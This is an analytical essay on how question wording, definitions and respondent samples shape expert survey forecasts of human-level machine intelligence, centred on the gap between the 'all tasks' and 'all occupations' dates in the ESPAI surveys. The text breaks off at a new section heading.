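# How question wording and assumptions shape expert forecasts of machine intelligence

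## How surveys ask when machines will match people

Expert surveys on machine intelligence ask people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) when machines will be able to do what people do. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counted nineteen such surveys, the earliest from 1972. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, ran the largest such survey to that date, collecting answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues.

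*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reported two dates from that survey. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date for machines able to do every occupation by the same standard was 2116, 69 years later, even though jobs consist of tasks and machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. The two groups of respondents were comparable, because they came from one pool and were randomly assigned to the question about tasks or the one about occupations.

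### The curve behind a date

A person who is unsure when something will happen can still estimate how likely it is to have happened by any given year. Plotted by year, those probabilities form a cumulative probability curve. The curve starts near zero and climbs, and it can't fall because whatever has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2041. The "50% date" is the year in which the curve reaches one half.

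Each respondent gives only three points on the curve, each a year paired with a probability. Suppose an invented respondent, Maria, answers in 2023. The form asks how many years from now she thinks the probability that machines can do every task will reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and she writes 5, 20 and 60. Her three pairs are 2028 with 10%, 2043 with 50% and 2083 with 90%. Her 50% date is 2043, but that isn't a prediction that the machines will arrive that year. The date alone doesn't show how she spreads her probability, with 10% on arrival by 2028, 40% on the next fifteen years, 40% on the four decades from 2043 to 2083, and 10% on a later date or never.

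Maria could instead have received a form that asked for the probability that the machines will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. If she is consistent, her answers will lie on the same curve, at about 27% for 2033, 50% for 2043 and 77% for 2063. With either form, the analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and then average the curves. Each step requires its own judgments, as Adamczewski wrote in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024).

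Respondents give inconsistent forecasts more often than one might expect from researchers who work with probabilities. In 2023, about 200 of the 2,752 people who answered the timing questions gave a lower probability for a later year than for an earlier one at least once. Grace and colleagues excluded those answers.

Some questions ask for a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing assuming another is true. Suppose Maria sees a 50% chance that machines that match people will exist by 2043, assuming no war or other disaster stops research. If she sees a 10% chance of such a disaster, and it would mean the machines won't exist by 2043, then her probability without the assumption is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. In general, the probability of A given B is the probability of A and B together divided by the probability of B, which here is 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5. Quoting the 50% without the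 assumption makes Maria sound a little more confident than she is.

### Who answered

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups in 2012 and 2013: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. The response rate ran from 10% among the Greek researchers to 65% among the Oxford attendees, whose conferences Müller and Bostrom had hosted. The Oxford group supplied 72 of the 170 replies and gave the earliest dates, with a median of 2040 for a 50% chance of machines matching people, against 2050 for the most cited authors. The overall median of 2040 therefore depends a good deal on the Oxford group's large share of the replies.

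The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) polls published researchers instead of conference audiences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round, which surveyed researchers with papers at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2022 and 2023 with almost the same questions. In 2022 it contacted a random half of the researchers who had published at those two conferences. In 2023 it contacted everyone it could reach from six publication venues and paid each respondent $50 or the equivalent. Adding venues seems to have changed the forecasts little. Respondents from the four new venues and those from the original two gave dates about three months apart for a 50% chance that machines can do every task.

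In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed a new sample of authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences. They also went back to the 352 people who had answered in 2016 and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers.

| Survey | When | Replies (share of those contacted) | Milestone | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | Most professions | 2040 |
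| ESPAI 2016 | May–June 2016 | 352 (21%) | All tasks; all occupations | 2061; 2138 |
| Zhang and colleagues, new sample | 2019–20 | 524 (20%), 296 of them usable for the forecasts | Almost all economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2016 respondents | 2019 | 84 (24%), 49 of them matched | All tasks | 2076 |
| ESPAI 2022 | June–August 2022 | 738 (17%) | All tasks; all occupations | 2060; 2164 |
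| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | All tasks; all occupations | 2047; 2116 |

The dates in the last column were not all calculated the same way. Müller and Bostrom took the median of individual answers, while the later teams combined respondents' whole probability curves, using more than one method.

The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with a record of very accurate forecasts in past tournaments. Unlike ESPAI, which takes a fresh sample each time, LEAP uses a standing panel, so the researchers can track how the same people's views change.

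AI Impacts ran ESPAI a fourth time in 2024, but the 2023 figures still seem to be the newest available. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, posted on 31 October 2025, that the 2024 results were "coming soon". AI Impacts had still posted none on its blog in January 2026, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, quotes the 2047 date from the 2023 survey.

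### How ESPAI assigns its questions

Each ESPAI respondent sees only part of the survey. The software sends each person down a random path, and most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents, according to AI Impacts. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question in 2023 answered it, though the survey's design has led some critics to suppose that many people skipped questions.

Two of these random draws affect the forecast dates. One determines whether a person gets the question about all tasks or the series of questions that ends with all occupations. The 2023 survey had 1,714 usable answers about tasks and 774 about occupations, and the 2022 survey had 461 and 202. The other draw, at even odds, determines whether the person gives years for set probabilities or probabilities for set years throughout the survey.

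Surveys can test the effect of wording by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question. The two groups should then hold similar beliefs, so a large gap between their answers has to come from the questions or from chance. Chance becomes a poor explanation as the groups grow and the gap recurs. The gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations exceeded sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

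### The two definitions

ESPAI's milestone for tasks is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The questionnaire respondents saw, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), defines HLMI in a few short sentences, and nearly every phrase adds a condition.

- "Unaided machines" excludes a person working with a machine, however little the person does.
- "Every task" means that one task on which people keep the lead is enough to hold the milestone back.
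- "Better and more cheaply than human workers" sets two tests. A robot that operates more skilfully than a surgeon but costs more fails. The phrase leaves open whether the machine has to beat an average worker or the best one.
- The respondent is to ignore any part of a task for which being human is itself an advantage. The questionnaire's example is being accepted as a member of a jury.
- "Think feasibility, not adoption" tells the respondent to date when machines could do the work, whether or not anyone puts them to it.

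Just before the request for numbers, respondents read a further instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". This instruction, the no-disruption clause, is separate from the definition.

The milestone for occupations is full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when all occupations are "fully automatable." An occupation becomes fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, with the same exception for the advantages of being human and the same instruction about feasibility. The questionnaire then restates the milestone as the point when, for any occupation, machines "could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply, which makes clear that the machines need not exist yet.

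Respondents asked about HLMI read the definition and immediately give their estimates. Those asked about FAOL first estimate when machines will automate four jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Next, they name an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to be automated, and estimate when that will happen. They then answer the question about all occupations, without ever reading the no-disruption clause.

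### Four kinds of wording choice

Anyone who writes a survey question about when machines will match people has to decide what event to ask about, how respondents will answer, who will judge whether the event has happened, and what respondents should assume.

Surveys that share a label can ask about different events. Müller and Bostrom also used "high-level machine intelligence", but they meant a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They coined the term to avoid phrases such as "artificial general intelligence" that respondents might associate with a particular camp. One expert replied that it was impossible to tell what a "typical human" is, and Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should have specified what "most" meant. The new sample in 2019 was given a third definition, in which machines collectively do more than 90% of economically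 relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This definition has no cost requirement. ESPAI's requirement that machines do every task is the strictest of the three, and the ESPAI team wrote in 2017 that, other things being equal, the older, looser definitions should produce earlier dates.

In a fixed-probabilities question, respondents get a probability and give a year; in a fixed-years question, they get a year and give a probability. Smaller details of the format also matter. Müller and Bostrom let people choose any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". Only 4% of respondents ticked that box for the 50% chance, but more than 16% did for the 90% chance. Without such a box, some ESPAI respondents typed "never" or "infinity" where the form expected a number.

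In ESPAI, each respondent decides privately what would count as HLMI, including what "every task" covers. There is no referee and no set date for declaring whether HLMI has arrived. The 2022 questionnaire has a box for comments on how the respondent interpreted the question, which is some acknowledgement of the problem. The problem also affects the survey's narrower tasks. AI Impacts kept all the 2016 tasks in its later rounds, whether or not its own researchers thought machines had already mastered them, so a respondent could be forecasting a date for something that a colleague regarded as done. One remedy is a panel-verdict question, which asks what share of a named panel will later say that the event has happened, so that the forecast is about something people can count.

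Assumptions make a forecast conditional. The no-disruption clause is the mildest example. Müller and Bostrom used a stronger assumption in a follow-up question, which asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to estimate how likely machines far better than people would be within two years and within thirty years of it. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Because the question assumed HLMI, these answers don't estimate when or whether it will arrive. A survey can go further and ask respondents to assume a whole scenario.

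### Framing effects and real differences

If two wordings of a question mean the same thing but produce different dates, the difference is a framing effect, because the phrasing changed the answers while the respondents' beliefs stayed the same. If the wordings mean different things, the difference may be what the survey should find. A workable test is whether someone with a single settled set of beliefs could give both answers without contradicting herself.

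Some survey questions give a year and ask how likely it is that machines will match people by then. Others give a probability and ask for the year when it will be reached. Both formats ask for points on the same curve, and Grace and colleagues called them logically equivalent in their account of the 2016 survey, so one person's answers to both should agree. Yet respondents given fixed years gave answers that implied later dates in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Because the surveys assigned the formats at random, there is little doubt that the difference is a framing effect.

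A forecaster can reasonably expect machines to handle most professions before they can handle every task. But respondents were not randomly assigned to these two definitions, which come from surveys of different groups in different years. We therefore can't tell how much of the 21-year gap between Müller and Bostrom's 2040 and ESPAI's 2061 is due to the definition.

The 2019 survey used a looser and a stricter definition in the same year, but it too gave them to different groups. A new sample, given the looser definition, forecast 2060, while 49 people from the 2016 survey, given the stricter one, forecast 2076. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated the full 2016 sample's answers by their own method, they got 2058 for the strict definition, two years earlier than the new sample's date for the easier milestone. The data don't settle why. Opinion may have shifted toward later dates between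 the surveys. The 49 had moved from 2062 to 2076, though a shift of that size in so small a group could be chance. Or many respondents may have overlooked the difference between "every" and "almost all" and dated a general idea of human-level AI.

That second possibility deserves some weight, because few of these experts have already worked out a forecast. In 2023, only 7.6% of ESPAI respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI or something like it would be developed. People who form a view on the spot have little to base it on except the question itself.

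The gap between HLMI and FAOL is harder to classify than any of these. If occupations are made of tasks, Maria's probability for FAOL by any given year must be at least as high as her probability for HLMI, so her 50% date for FAOL can't be later than her 50% date for HLMI. Respondents as a group put it 69 years later. Only the HLMI question included the no-disruption clause, and Maria could allow for that without contradiction, as her 50% and 45% show, but an allowance of that size would explain far less than 69 years. Grace and colleagues wrote that the gap would seem to be a framing effect insofar as the two terms refer to the same event, and that they did not know what accounts for it.

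## All tasks or all occupations

Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap between the 50% dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), and its size has varied. The FAOL date was at least 75 years later than the HLMI date in the 2016 survey, 104 years later in the 2022 survey and 69 years later in the 2023 survey.

| Survey | HLMI answers | HLMI 10% date | HLMI 50% date | FAOL answers | FAOL 10% date | FAOL 50% date |
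|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 259 | 2025 | 2061 | 97 | 2036 | 2136 or 2138 |
| ESPAI 2022 | 461 | 2029 | 2060 | 202 | 2050 | 2164 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues give both 2136 and 2138 as the date from the 2016 survey. The original paper put the date 122 years away, or 2138. The 2016 counts include some answers that the later cleaning rules would have excluded.

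The gap also appears in the raw answers, so the analysts' curve fitting did not create it. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), people asked to give years for set probabilities gave medians of 40 years for an even chance of HLMI and 90 years for an even chance of FAOL. Adamczewski found medians of 20 and 70 years in the 2023 data, again a difference of fifty. The gap was also wide among people who gave probabilities for set years. In 2023, their median chance of arrival within twenty years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

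The 2116 date is much less reliable than the gap. Half the 2023 respondents gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so their forecasts stopped at 2073, and their median probability of FAOL by then was only 10%. Their probabilities for later years come from a fitted curve, which eventually rises to 100% even if the respondent thinks FAOL is impossible. A former AI Impacts employee made this point in a LessWrong post, *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, and was comfortable rounding "AGI by 2116" to "AGI maybe never". The employee also took the swings in the FAOL date, 28 years later and then 48 years earlier, as a sign that the survey measures it badly, though small samples probably account for some of the swing.

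### Why the two dates should coincide

The shorter of two arguments that machines capable of every task could do every occupation counts an occupation as a long, complicated task. Katja Grace originally meant "task" that broadly, according to the former employee, and the FAOL definition uses the phrase "carry out the task" to refer to an occupation. On this reading, HLMI includes every occupation by definition. It may also include tasks that belong to no occupation, so HLMI can arrive later than FAOL but not earlier. AI Impacts drew the same conclusion in its account of the 2016 results.

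The verbs would have given a careful reader another reason to forecast FAOL earlier than HLMI. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that respondents estimated when HLMI would exist, whereas FAOL requires only that the machines "could be built".

The longer argument treats an occupation as a bundle of smaller tasks. It depends on an extra premise, that machines able to do every part can also do the whole. A surgeon examines patients, decides whether to operate, cuts, stitches and checks on recovery. A machine could beat surgeons at each of these without being able to notice a torn blood vessel during a routine operation and change the plan. Noticing the tear and changing the plan can reasonably be counted as tasks too, so that "every task" already covers them, but this supports the premise only for respondents who count as tasks things that nobody would write on a list of a surgeon's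 duties.

Cost raises the same difficulty. Five machines might each do their part of an operation more cheaply than a surgeon, while the handovers between them cost more than the surgeon's salary. If managing the handovers counts as a task, HLMI requires machines to do that more cheaply too. Otherwise, the surgeon keeps the job even after machines can do every task more cheaply.

A manager's job is harder to break into tasks. Hiring people and dividing a budget are plainly tasks, but answering for the results is less clearly one. It means being the person the board can dismiss or a customer can sue, and it's hard to see how a machine could do that "better and more cheaply". If the exception for advantages of being human covers this responsibility, it drops out of both questions and can't make the forecast dates differ. But a respondent might well not extend the exception from jurors to managers,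 and could then expect machines to do every managerial task by 2050 but firms to still need human managers in 2100.

The argument also holds only if respondents take "every task" literally. Suppose an economy has ten occupations of ten tasks each, and machines can do 90 of the 100 tasks. Machines can fully do nine occupations if the remaining ten tasks all belong to one occupation, but none if each occupation has one of them. A respondent who reads "every task" as "nearly every task" can therefore forecast a much later date for FAOL without contradicting herself, because the last few tasks may be scattered across most occupations.

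Some respondents probably did interpret it that way. In 2023 the combined forecast for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was 27 years, three years longer than the forecast for doing every task. The forecasts for surgeons and AI researchers were longer still. Different random subsets of respondents answered these questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. Nobody knew whether humans could solve the mathematical problems, which could explain the longer forecast for those problems but not for surgery or AI research, which people already do.

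### Could the respondents have meant both dates?

Respondents may have understood "task" and "occupation" differently, which is roughly the former employee's best guess. They may have taken a task to be narrow and well specified, and an occupation to also include responsibilities too broad or vague to count as tasks. If so, the dates could be honest answers to different questions.

In the January 2024 preprint of the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues suggest two other possible misreadings, based on their experience testing the questions. Respondents might have assumed that occupations include physical work but tasks do not. Or they might have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

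Doubts about robots' physical skills don't seem to explain the late dates well. In 2016 the median respondent gave an even chance of automating truck drivers within 10 years and surgeons within 30, but AI researchers, who work at desks, within 50. The 2023 respondents also wrote in an occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable. If doubts about physical skills had led to the late dates, one would expect more manual jobs and fewer programming jobs among the answers. The largest group of answers, 91, named computing and mathematical jobs, followed by 77 for the sciences, 56 for healthcare practitioners and technicians, and 49 for management.

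The people who answered about occupations saw the feasibility instruction at the start and again when the form asked them to name the last occupation, which counts against the reading that they were dating adoption. As the LessWrong post points out, anyone who still dated adoption would also be making the odd forecast that firms would go on hiring people for more than fifty years after machines could do any job better and more cheaply.

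Another ESPAI question casts doubt on a long delay between the two milestones on any of these readings. It asks respondents to assume that HLMI exists and to give the probability that machines will be vastly better than humans at all professions within thirty years. The median was 50% in 2016 and 60% in 2022 and 2023. Such machines would exceed, or at least very nearly meet, what FAOL requires. So the typical respondent who thought about HLMI first gave something like FAOL at least an even chance of following within three decades, while answers to the separate FAOL question put the two milestones about seven decades apart. The wording isn't a perfect match, since machines count as vastly better if they are either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, but the answers are still hard to reconcile with a settled belief that FAOL will come a lifetime after HLMI.

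One reader who commented on *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* suggested instead that some respondents may have chosen very late dates to avoid admitting that AI could take over, since automating everything would include automating managerial and political decisions. But "every task" includes those decisions too, so this explanation works only if the word "occupations" brings bosses and politicians to mind in a way that "tasks" doesn't.

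### What the warm-up questions do

People answer warm-up questions about particular occupations before they reach FAOL. The 2016 medians, which AI Impacts published before any curve fitting, show the forecasts these questions lead to.

| Milestone, in the order of the form | Median years until an even chance | Median chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 75% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 20% |
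| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 60% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 1% |
| An occupation among the last | 100 | 0% |
| All occupations (FAOL) | 90 | 0.01% |
| All tasks (HLMI), asked separately | 40 | 10% |

The median date for all occupations is ten years earlier than the median for an occupation among the last to be automated, even though machines can't do all occupations before they can do each one. Some respondents evidently gave an earlier date for all occupations than they had just given for one of them. But the two medians are close together and far from the HLMI figure, as one would expect if respondents more or less repeated their previous answer at the final question.

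Changes between 2022 and 2023 also fit this account. Among people who gave years for set probabilities, the typical 50% date moved about 38 years closer for FAOL, about 32 years closer for the last occupation and about 22 years closer for the job of AI researcher. It moved about 12 years closer for HLMI and barely moved for truck drivers. FAOL forecasts seem to follow people's views about the hardest job, but the samples are small, and the FAOL shift could have been anywhere from 13 to 62 years.

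Psychologists have studied what happens when a question names the parts of a category. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event it describes. Each description calls up some amount of evidence in a person's mind, which Tversky and Koehler called its support. The judged probability of a hypothesis A against its alternative B is then

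P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s stands for support. Listing the parts of a category, or "unpacking" it, tends to increase its support, because the list reminds people of cases that the single phrase left out. In one of their experiments, students put the chance that a random death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and those estimates added up to 73%.

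The theory predicts that listing occupations will make FAOL seem less likely rather than more likely, because FAOL requires all of them to be automated. The alternative is that at least one occupation still needs people, and the warm-up questions unpack this alternative. The respondent thinks about surgeons still being needed, then AI researchers, then whichever job she believes will be automated last. Suppose Maria starts with support of 2 for FAOL by 2060 and 2 for the alternative, so she judges the probability to be 50%. If the list raises support for the alternative to 6, her probability falls to 2 / (2 + 6), or 25%, although she has learned nothing new about machines.

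This explanation predicts a gap in the right direction, but naming a few jobs probably can't account for all of it. To get from the 30% chance of HLMI within twenty years to the 2% chance of FAOL, support for the alternative would have to grow about 21-fold relative to support for the milestone. In the experiment on causes of death, the probabilities of the parts added up to only about a quarter more than the probability of the whole.

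Asking respondents which occupation will be automated last may affect their forecasts more than the list of occupations does, because it makes them look for the hardest obstacle. All tasks or occupations are automated only when the last one is, so a respondent who has just written "100 years" for the last occupation should give at least 100 years for all of them. A respondent who reads "every task" and types a number may never have looked for the hardest task. If so, the answer about occupations is more carefully considered, and the HLMI date is too early even by the respondents' own beliefs.

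ESPAI also provides some evidence against that conclusion. It asks people how long they have worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level ability the area has covered in that time. Extending each answer in a straight line gave a median of 19 more years in 2023, fairly close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. Most respondents said progress had sped up during their careers, so a straight line should overestimate the time remaining. The method gives the HLMI date only modest support because, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can say how many areas have to reach human level before machines can do everything.

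Warm-up questions may also have affected the HLMI forecasts. The former AI Impacts employee suggests that people asked about HLMI had first forecast dates for four narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, and took these fairly easy examples as typical of "every task". This can't explain the gap in the first survey, which was already at least 75 years. In that 2016 questionnaire, the HLMI question was in the first of seven parts and the narrow tasks were in the fifth.

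### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Random assignment shows that the difference comes from the questions, but it doesn't show which part of them is responsible, because the two forms differ in several ways at once. In 2016, AI Impacts summed up the result by writing that asking about specific jobs "massively changes" the forecasts. That may be right, but the data would look the same if the word "occupation" had caused the change.

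A better survey would vary the differences independently. It would randomly assign whether each person is asked about tasks or occupations, whether warm-up questions come first, and whether the no-disruption clause appears, though the clause probably matters least. The warm-up questions about tasks would match those about occupations, including one asking people to name a task that will be among the last automated and estimate when that will happen. With eight groups, the 2,488 usable answers from 2023 would have put about 311 people in each, more than the 202 who answered about FAOL in 2022.

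| Explanation | Change to the form | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up questions push dates back | Remove them before FAOL, add them before HLMI | FAOL comes earlier, HLMI comes later |
| Respondents read "task" narrowly | Say that a whole job counts as one task | HLMI comes later |
| Respondents read "every" as "nearly every" | Ask HLMI respondents to date 99% of tasks first | HLMI comes later |
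| Respondents allow for disasters in FAOL only | Add the no-disruption clause to FAOL | FAOL comes earlier |
| Respondents date adoption in FAOL | Ask for an adoption date separately | FAOL comes earlier |

If the gap stayed near its present size after all of these changes, the leading explanation would be that people really do expect different things of tasks and jobs. More likely, several of the changes would each close part of the gap, and the crossed design would show how much each contributes.

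*high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* proposes asking some people both questions. This is easy and worth doing, but it tests something different from asking each person only one, because many people who see both will notice the connection and adjust their answers. Knowing which answer they change would be useful, since it would suggest which date they trust less. The post also proposes using existing data to check whether people who happened to get harder narrow tasks gave later dates for HLMI. This can only work in a survey that asked about the narrow tasks first.

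Answers that AI Impacts already holds may also be informative. The 2016 survey asked about a tenth of respondents how they had interpreted the timing question, and another tenth which considerations had mattered.

### How demanding each definition is

Other surveys' thresholds differ in how much work the machines must do, whom they must match, and whether they must also be cheaper.

| Survey | Work machines must do | Human standard | Must be cheaper | 50% date |
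|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions | At least as well as a typical human | No | 2040 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks people are paid to do | At or above the level of a typical human | No | 2028, 2043 or 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues, new sample, 2019 | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | Better than the median person paid to do the task | No | 2060 |
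| ESPAI 2023, HLMI | Every task | Better than human workers | Yes | 2047 |
| ESPAI 2023, FAOL | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Yes | 2116 |

The human standard varies more than it seems to. A typical human can't perform surgery, so a machine could do it "at least as well as a typical human" and still be unsafe in an operating theatre. Most respondents presumably had a typical surgeon in mind, but Müller and Bostrom didn't say so. Zhang and colleagues remove the ambiguity by comparing the machine with the median person paid to do the task, while ESPAI's "human workers" does not.

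The definitions also can't all be ranked by difficulty. HLMI is the strictest about tasks, but neither "most professions" nor "more than 90% of tasks" is always harder to meet than the other. In the economy with ten occupations, machines that do 90% of tasks might do no complete profession, or nearly all professions.

Müller and Bostrom's result also bears on the HLMI–FAOL gap. Their question was about professions and produced the date 2040, so asking about jobs doesn't by itself push forecasts into the next century. Their warm-up question, intended to get people thinking about what the milestone involves, asked which research approaches would contribute most. It led respondents to think about ways to succeed, whereas ESPAI's respondents thought about jobs that would resist automation. The comparison is only suggestive, because "most" is a far lower bar than "all" and the groups of respondents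 were different.

The cleanest evidence on how the choice of threshold affects forecasts comes from a survey that asked the same people about several thresholds. For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) approached randomly chosen attendees at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They defined human tasks as all the unique tasks that people are currently paid to do, and specified that jobs are made up of tasks. In their example, an AI system might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer.

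The median respondent gave an even chance that AI systems could collectively do 50% of these tasks in 10 years, 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. Respondents also forecast when a single broadly capable system could do the same work alone. Requiring a single system added 7.5 years to the 90% forecast and nothing to the 99% forecast. Fifteen people gave answers that meant "never" for 99% of tasks, compared with six for 90%.

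These respondents saw the thresholds on successive pages in ascending order. Anyone who has just given a date for 90% of tasks will see that 99% should come later, and may feel some pressure to make it much later. The new sample in 2019 saw only one threshold, and their date for "almost all" tasks was no earlier than the 2016 date for "every" task. The share of tasks seems to make a large difference to forecasts when respondents see two shares, but very little when they see only one.

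Comparing dates between surveys is riskier, even where the definitions nearly match. Respondents to the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues gave an even chance of machines doing 90% of tasks by 2043. A year later, the new sample in the survey by Zhang and colleagues gave 2060 for roughly the same milestone. The question format may explain some of the gap, since Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked only for years at set probabilities, which usually produces earlier dates. Their sample also explains some of it, because more than a quarter of the complete responses came from a conference on human-level AI, whose attendees were more optimistic than those at the two mainstream conferences. Even so, their respondents' date for 99% of tasks, 2068, is later than ESPAI's 2061 for every task, which is a harder milestone.

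Forecasts can vary greatly with who is asked, even when the wording stays the same. In a 2017 survey, the AI researcher Toby Walsh put the same question about HLMI to 200 authors from AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of an online article about a poker-playing program. AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* gives the 50% dates as 2061 for the AI experts, 2065 for the roboticists and 2039 for the readers. The 22-year gap between the AI experts and the readers is about the same as the gap between Müller and Bostrom's date and ESPAI's first one, so a change of respondents could produce a gap of that size even if the definition stayed the same.

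Differences can be even larger among published experts who answer the same survey. In 2016, Grace and colleagues found that respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with degrees from North America expected it in 74. Surveying a different mix of respondents could therefore move the forecast date by a decade or more, even if the question stayed the same.

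## Feasible or adopted

People forecasting when a job will be automated may be picturing the year employers stop hiring for it. ESPAI's questions are about an earlier date, the year machines could do the job whether or not anyone uses them. The gap between the two dates depends on the price of the machines, how much employers want them, and what counts as "could".

### Five dates for one machine

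ESPAI's task list includes telephone banking. The questionnaire describes a system that serves callers as well as human operators do, without annoying them more, and that handles one-off requests such as ordering a replacement card. Someone who asks when this will "happen" could mean any of five events.

- A lab could build it. The methods, data and computers exist, and a well-funded team that set out to build the system would succeed, though no team may have started.
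- Someone has built it and shown it working.
- It is on sale, so that a bank can sign a contract and connect its customers.
- It costs less than a worker. Each call costs the bank less with the machine than with an operator.
- Most employers use it.

Someone has to build a system before anyone can sell it, but the order of the last two events is harder to determine. The system may at first cost more than operators, and most banks may still buy it because it works at night. Banks can also automate before a machine is as good as an operator. Many already use recorded menus, which are worse than operators but much cheaper, so automated phone banking in a loose sense can spread before anyone can build what ESPAI describes.

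The surveys supply forecasts for only some of these events. Driving fills a few of the gaps that phone banking leaves.

| Event | Phone banking | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| A lab could build it | 2024 (ESPAI 2016) | – |
| Someone has built it, in public | 2027 (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) | 2029, for driving better than the median person (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) |
| It is on sale | – | – |
| It could cost less than a worker | – | 2027, for truck drivers (ESPAI 2016) |
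| Employers or customers use it | – | 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030 (LEAP, 2025) |

All but the last entry are 50% dates. The two from 2019 are medians among people who gave years for set probabilities, while the ESPAI dates combine both question formats. Among people who gave years, the median forecast for phone banking was six years away in 2016 (2022) and eight years away in 2019 (2027). A later date would be expected when the standard changes from "could build" to "has built", but only 16 people answered in 2016 and 26 in 2019.

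The dates in the driving column don't form a timeline. A machine that could replace truck drivers more cheaply is forecast for 2027, two years before the first demonstration of a vehicle that outdrives the median person, because different people made the two forecasts three years apart. The best-known summary of the 2027 forecast, the abstract of the 2016 results by Grace and colleagues, lists "driving a truck (by 2027)" among the things researchers predict AI will do better than people, without saying that respondents were estimating when this would be possible. None of the dates in the table is for a sale, although LEAP's definition of artificial general intelligence requires a product on sale.

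### What respondents are told to leave out

The instructions in ESPAI, a survey by AI Impacts, describe possibility in three ways. For a single task, such as phone banking, "feasible" means that a top lab could build a system to do it in under a year, whether or not the lab would choose to. For a job, the term is "fully automatable". For HLMI, respondents read "Think feasibility, not adoption" and then estimate how many years will pass before there is a 10%, 50% or 90% probability of HLMI "existing".

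The standard for single tasks is the most exact, since it specifies who would do the work, how long they would have and what to assume about their motives. The feasibility clause in the questions about HLMI and jobs specifies none of these. The time limit matters most. Suppose Maria thinks that a lab could build a robot surgeon with fifteen years of work. Without a limit, she could call the robot feasible today or in fourteen years, when a lab would need only one more year. Most respondents presumably mean something like the second, but they have to decide for themselves how much unfinished research "feasible" allows for.

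The word "existing," however, supports a later date. A machine that a lab could build but hasn't does not exist, so a literal reader would date HLMI to its construction, while a reader who gave more weight to the feasibility clause would date it earlier. The two dates would differ little if labs are racing to build such machines, but could differ by decades if governments forbid the work or nobody funds it.

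ESPAI's exception for advantages of being human and its feasibility clause exclude different things, although a preference for human staff is also one reason why employers might not adopt a machine. If diners enjoy being served by a person, a human waiter does the work better simply by being human, and without the exception no machine could meet the requirement to do it "better". The feasibility clause excludes anything that might delay the machine's use once it does the work well, such as union contracts and cautious managers.

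In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues told the new sample to ignore whole tasks that are "legally or culturally restricted to humans", whereas ESPAI excludes only aspects of tasks. If the law requires a pharmacist to hand over certain medicines, the 2019 wording excludes the task, while an ESPAI respondent has to decide whether a legal requirement counts as an advantage of being human. ESPAI's example of the jury member suggests that it does.

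The new sample's definition also had no feasibility clause and used the phrase "able to perform" to convey the same idea. The 49 people from 2016 who answered again read the clause. A clause with a strong effect should make dates earlier, but their 50% date was later than the new sample's. The groups differed in other ways too, so this is very weak evidence that the clause has little effect.

### What "more cheaply" brings back

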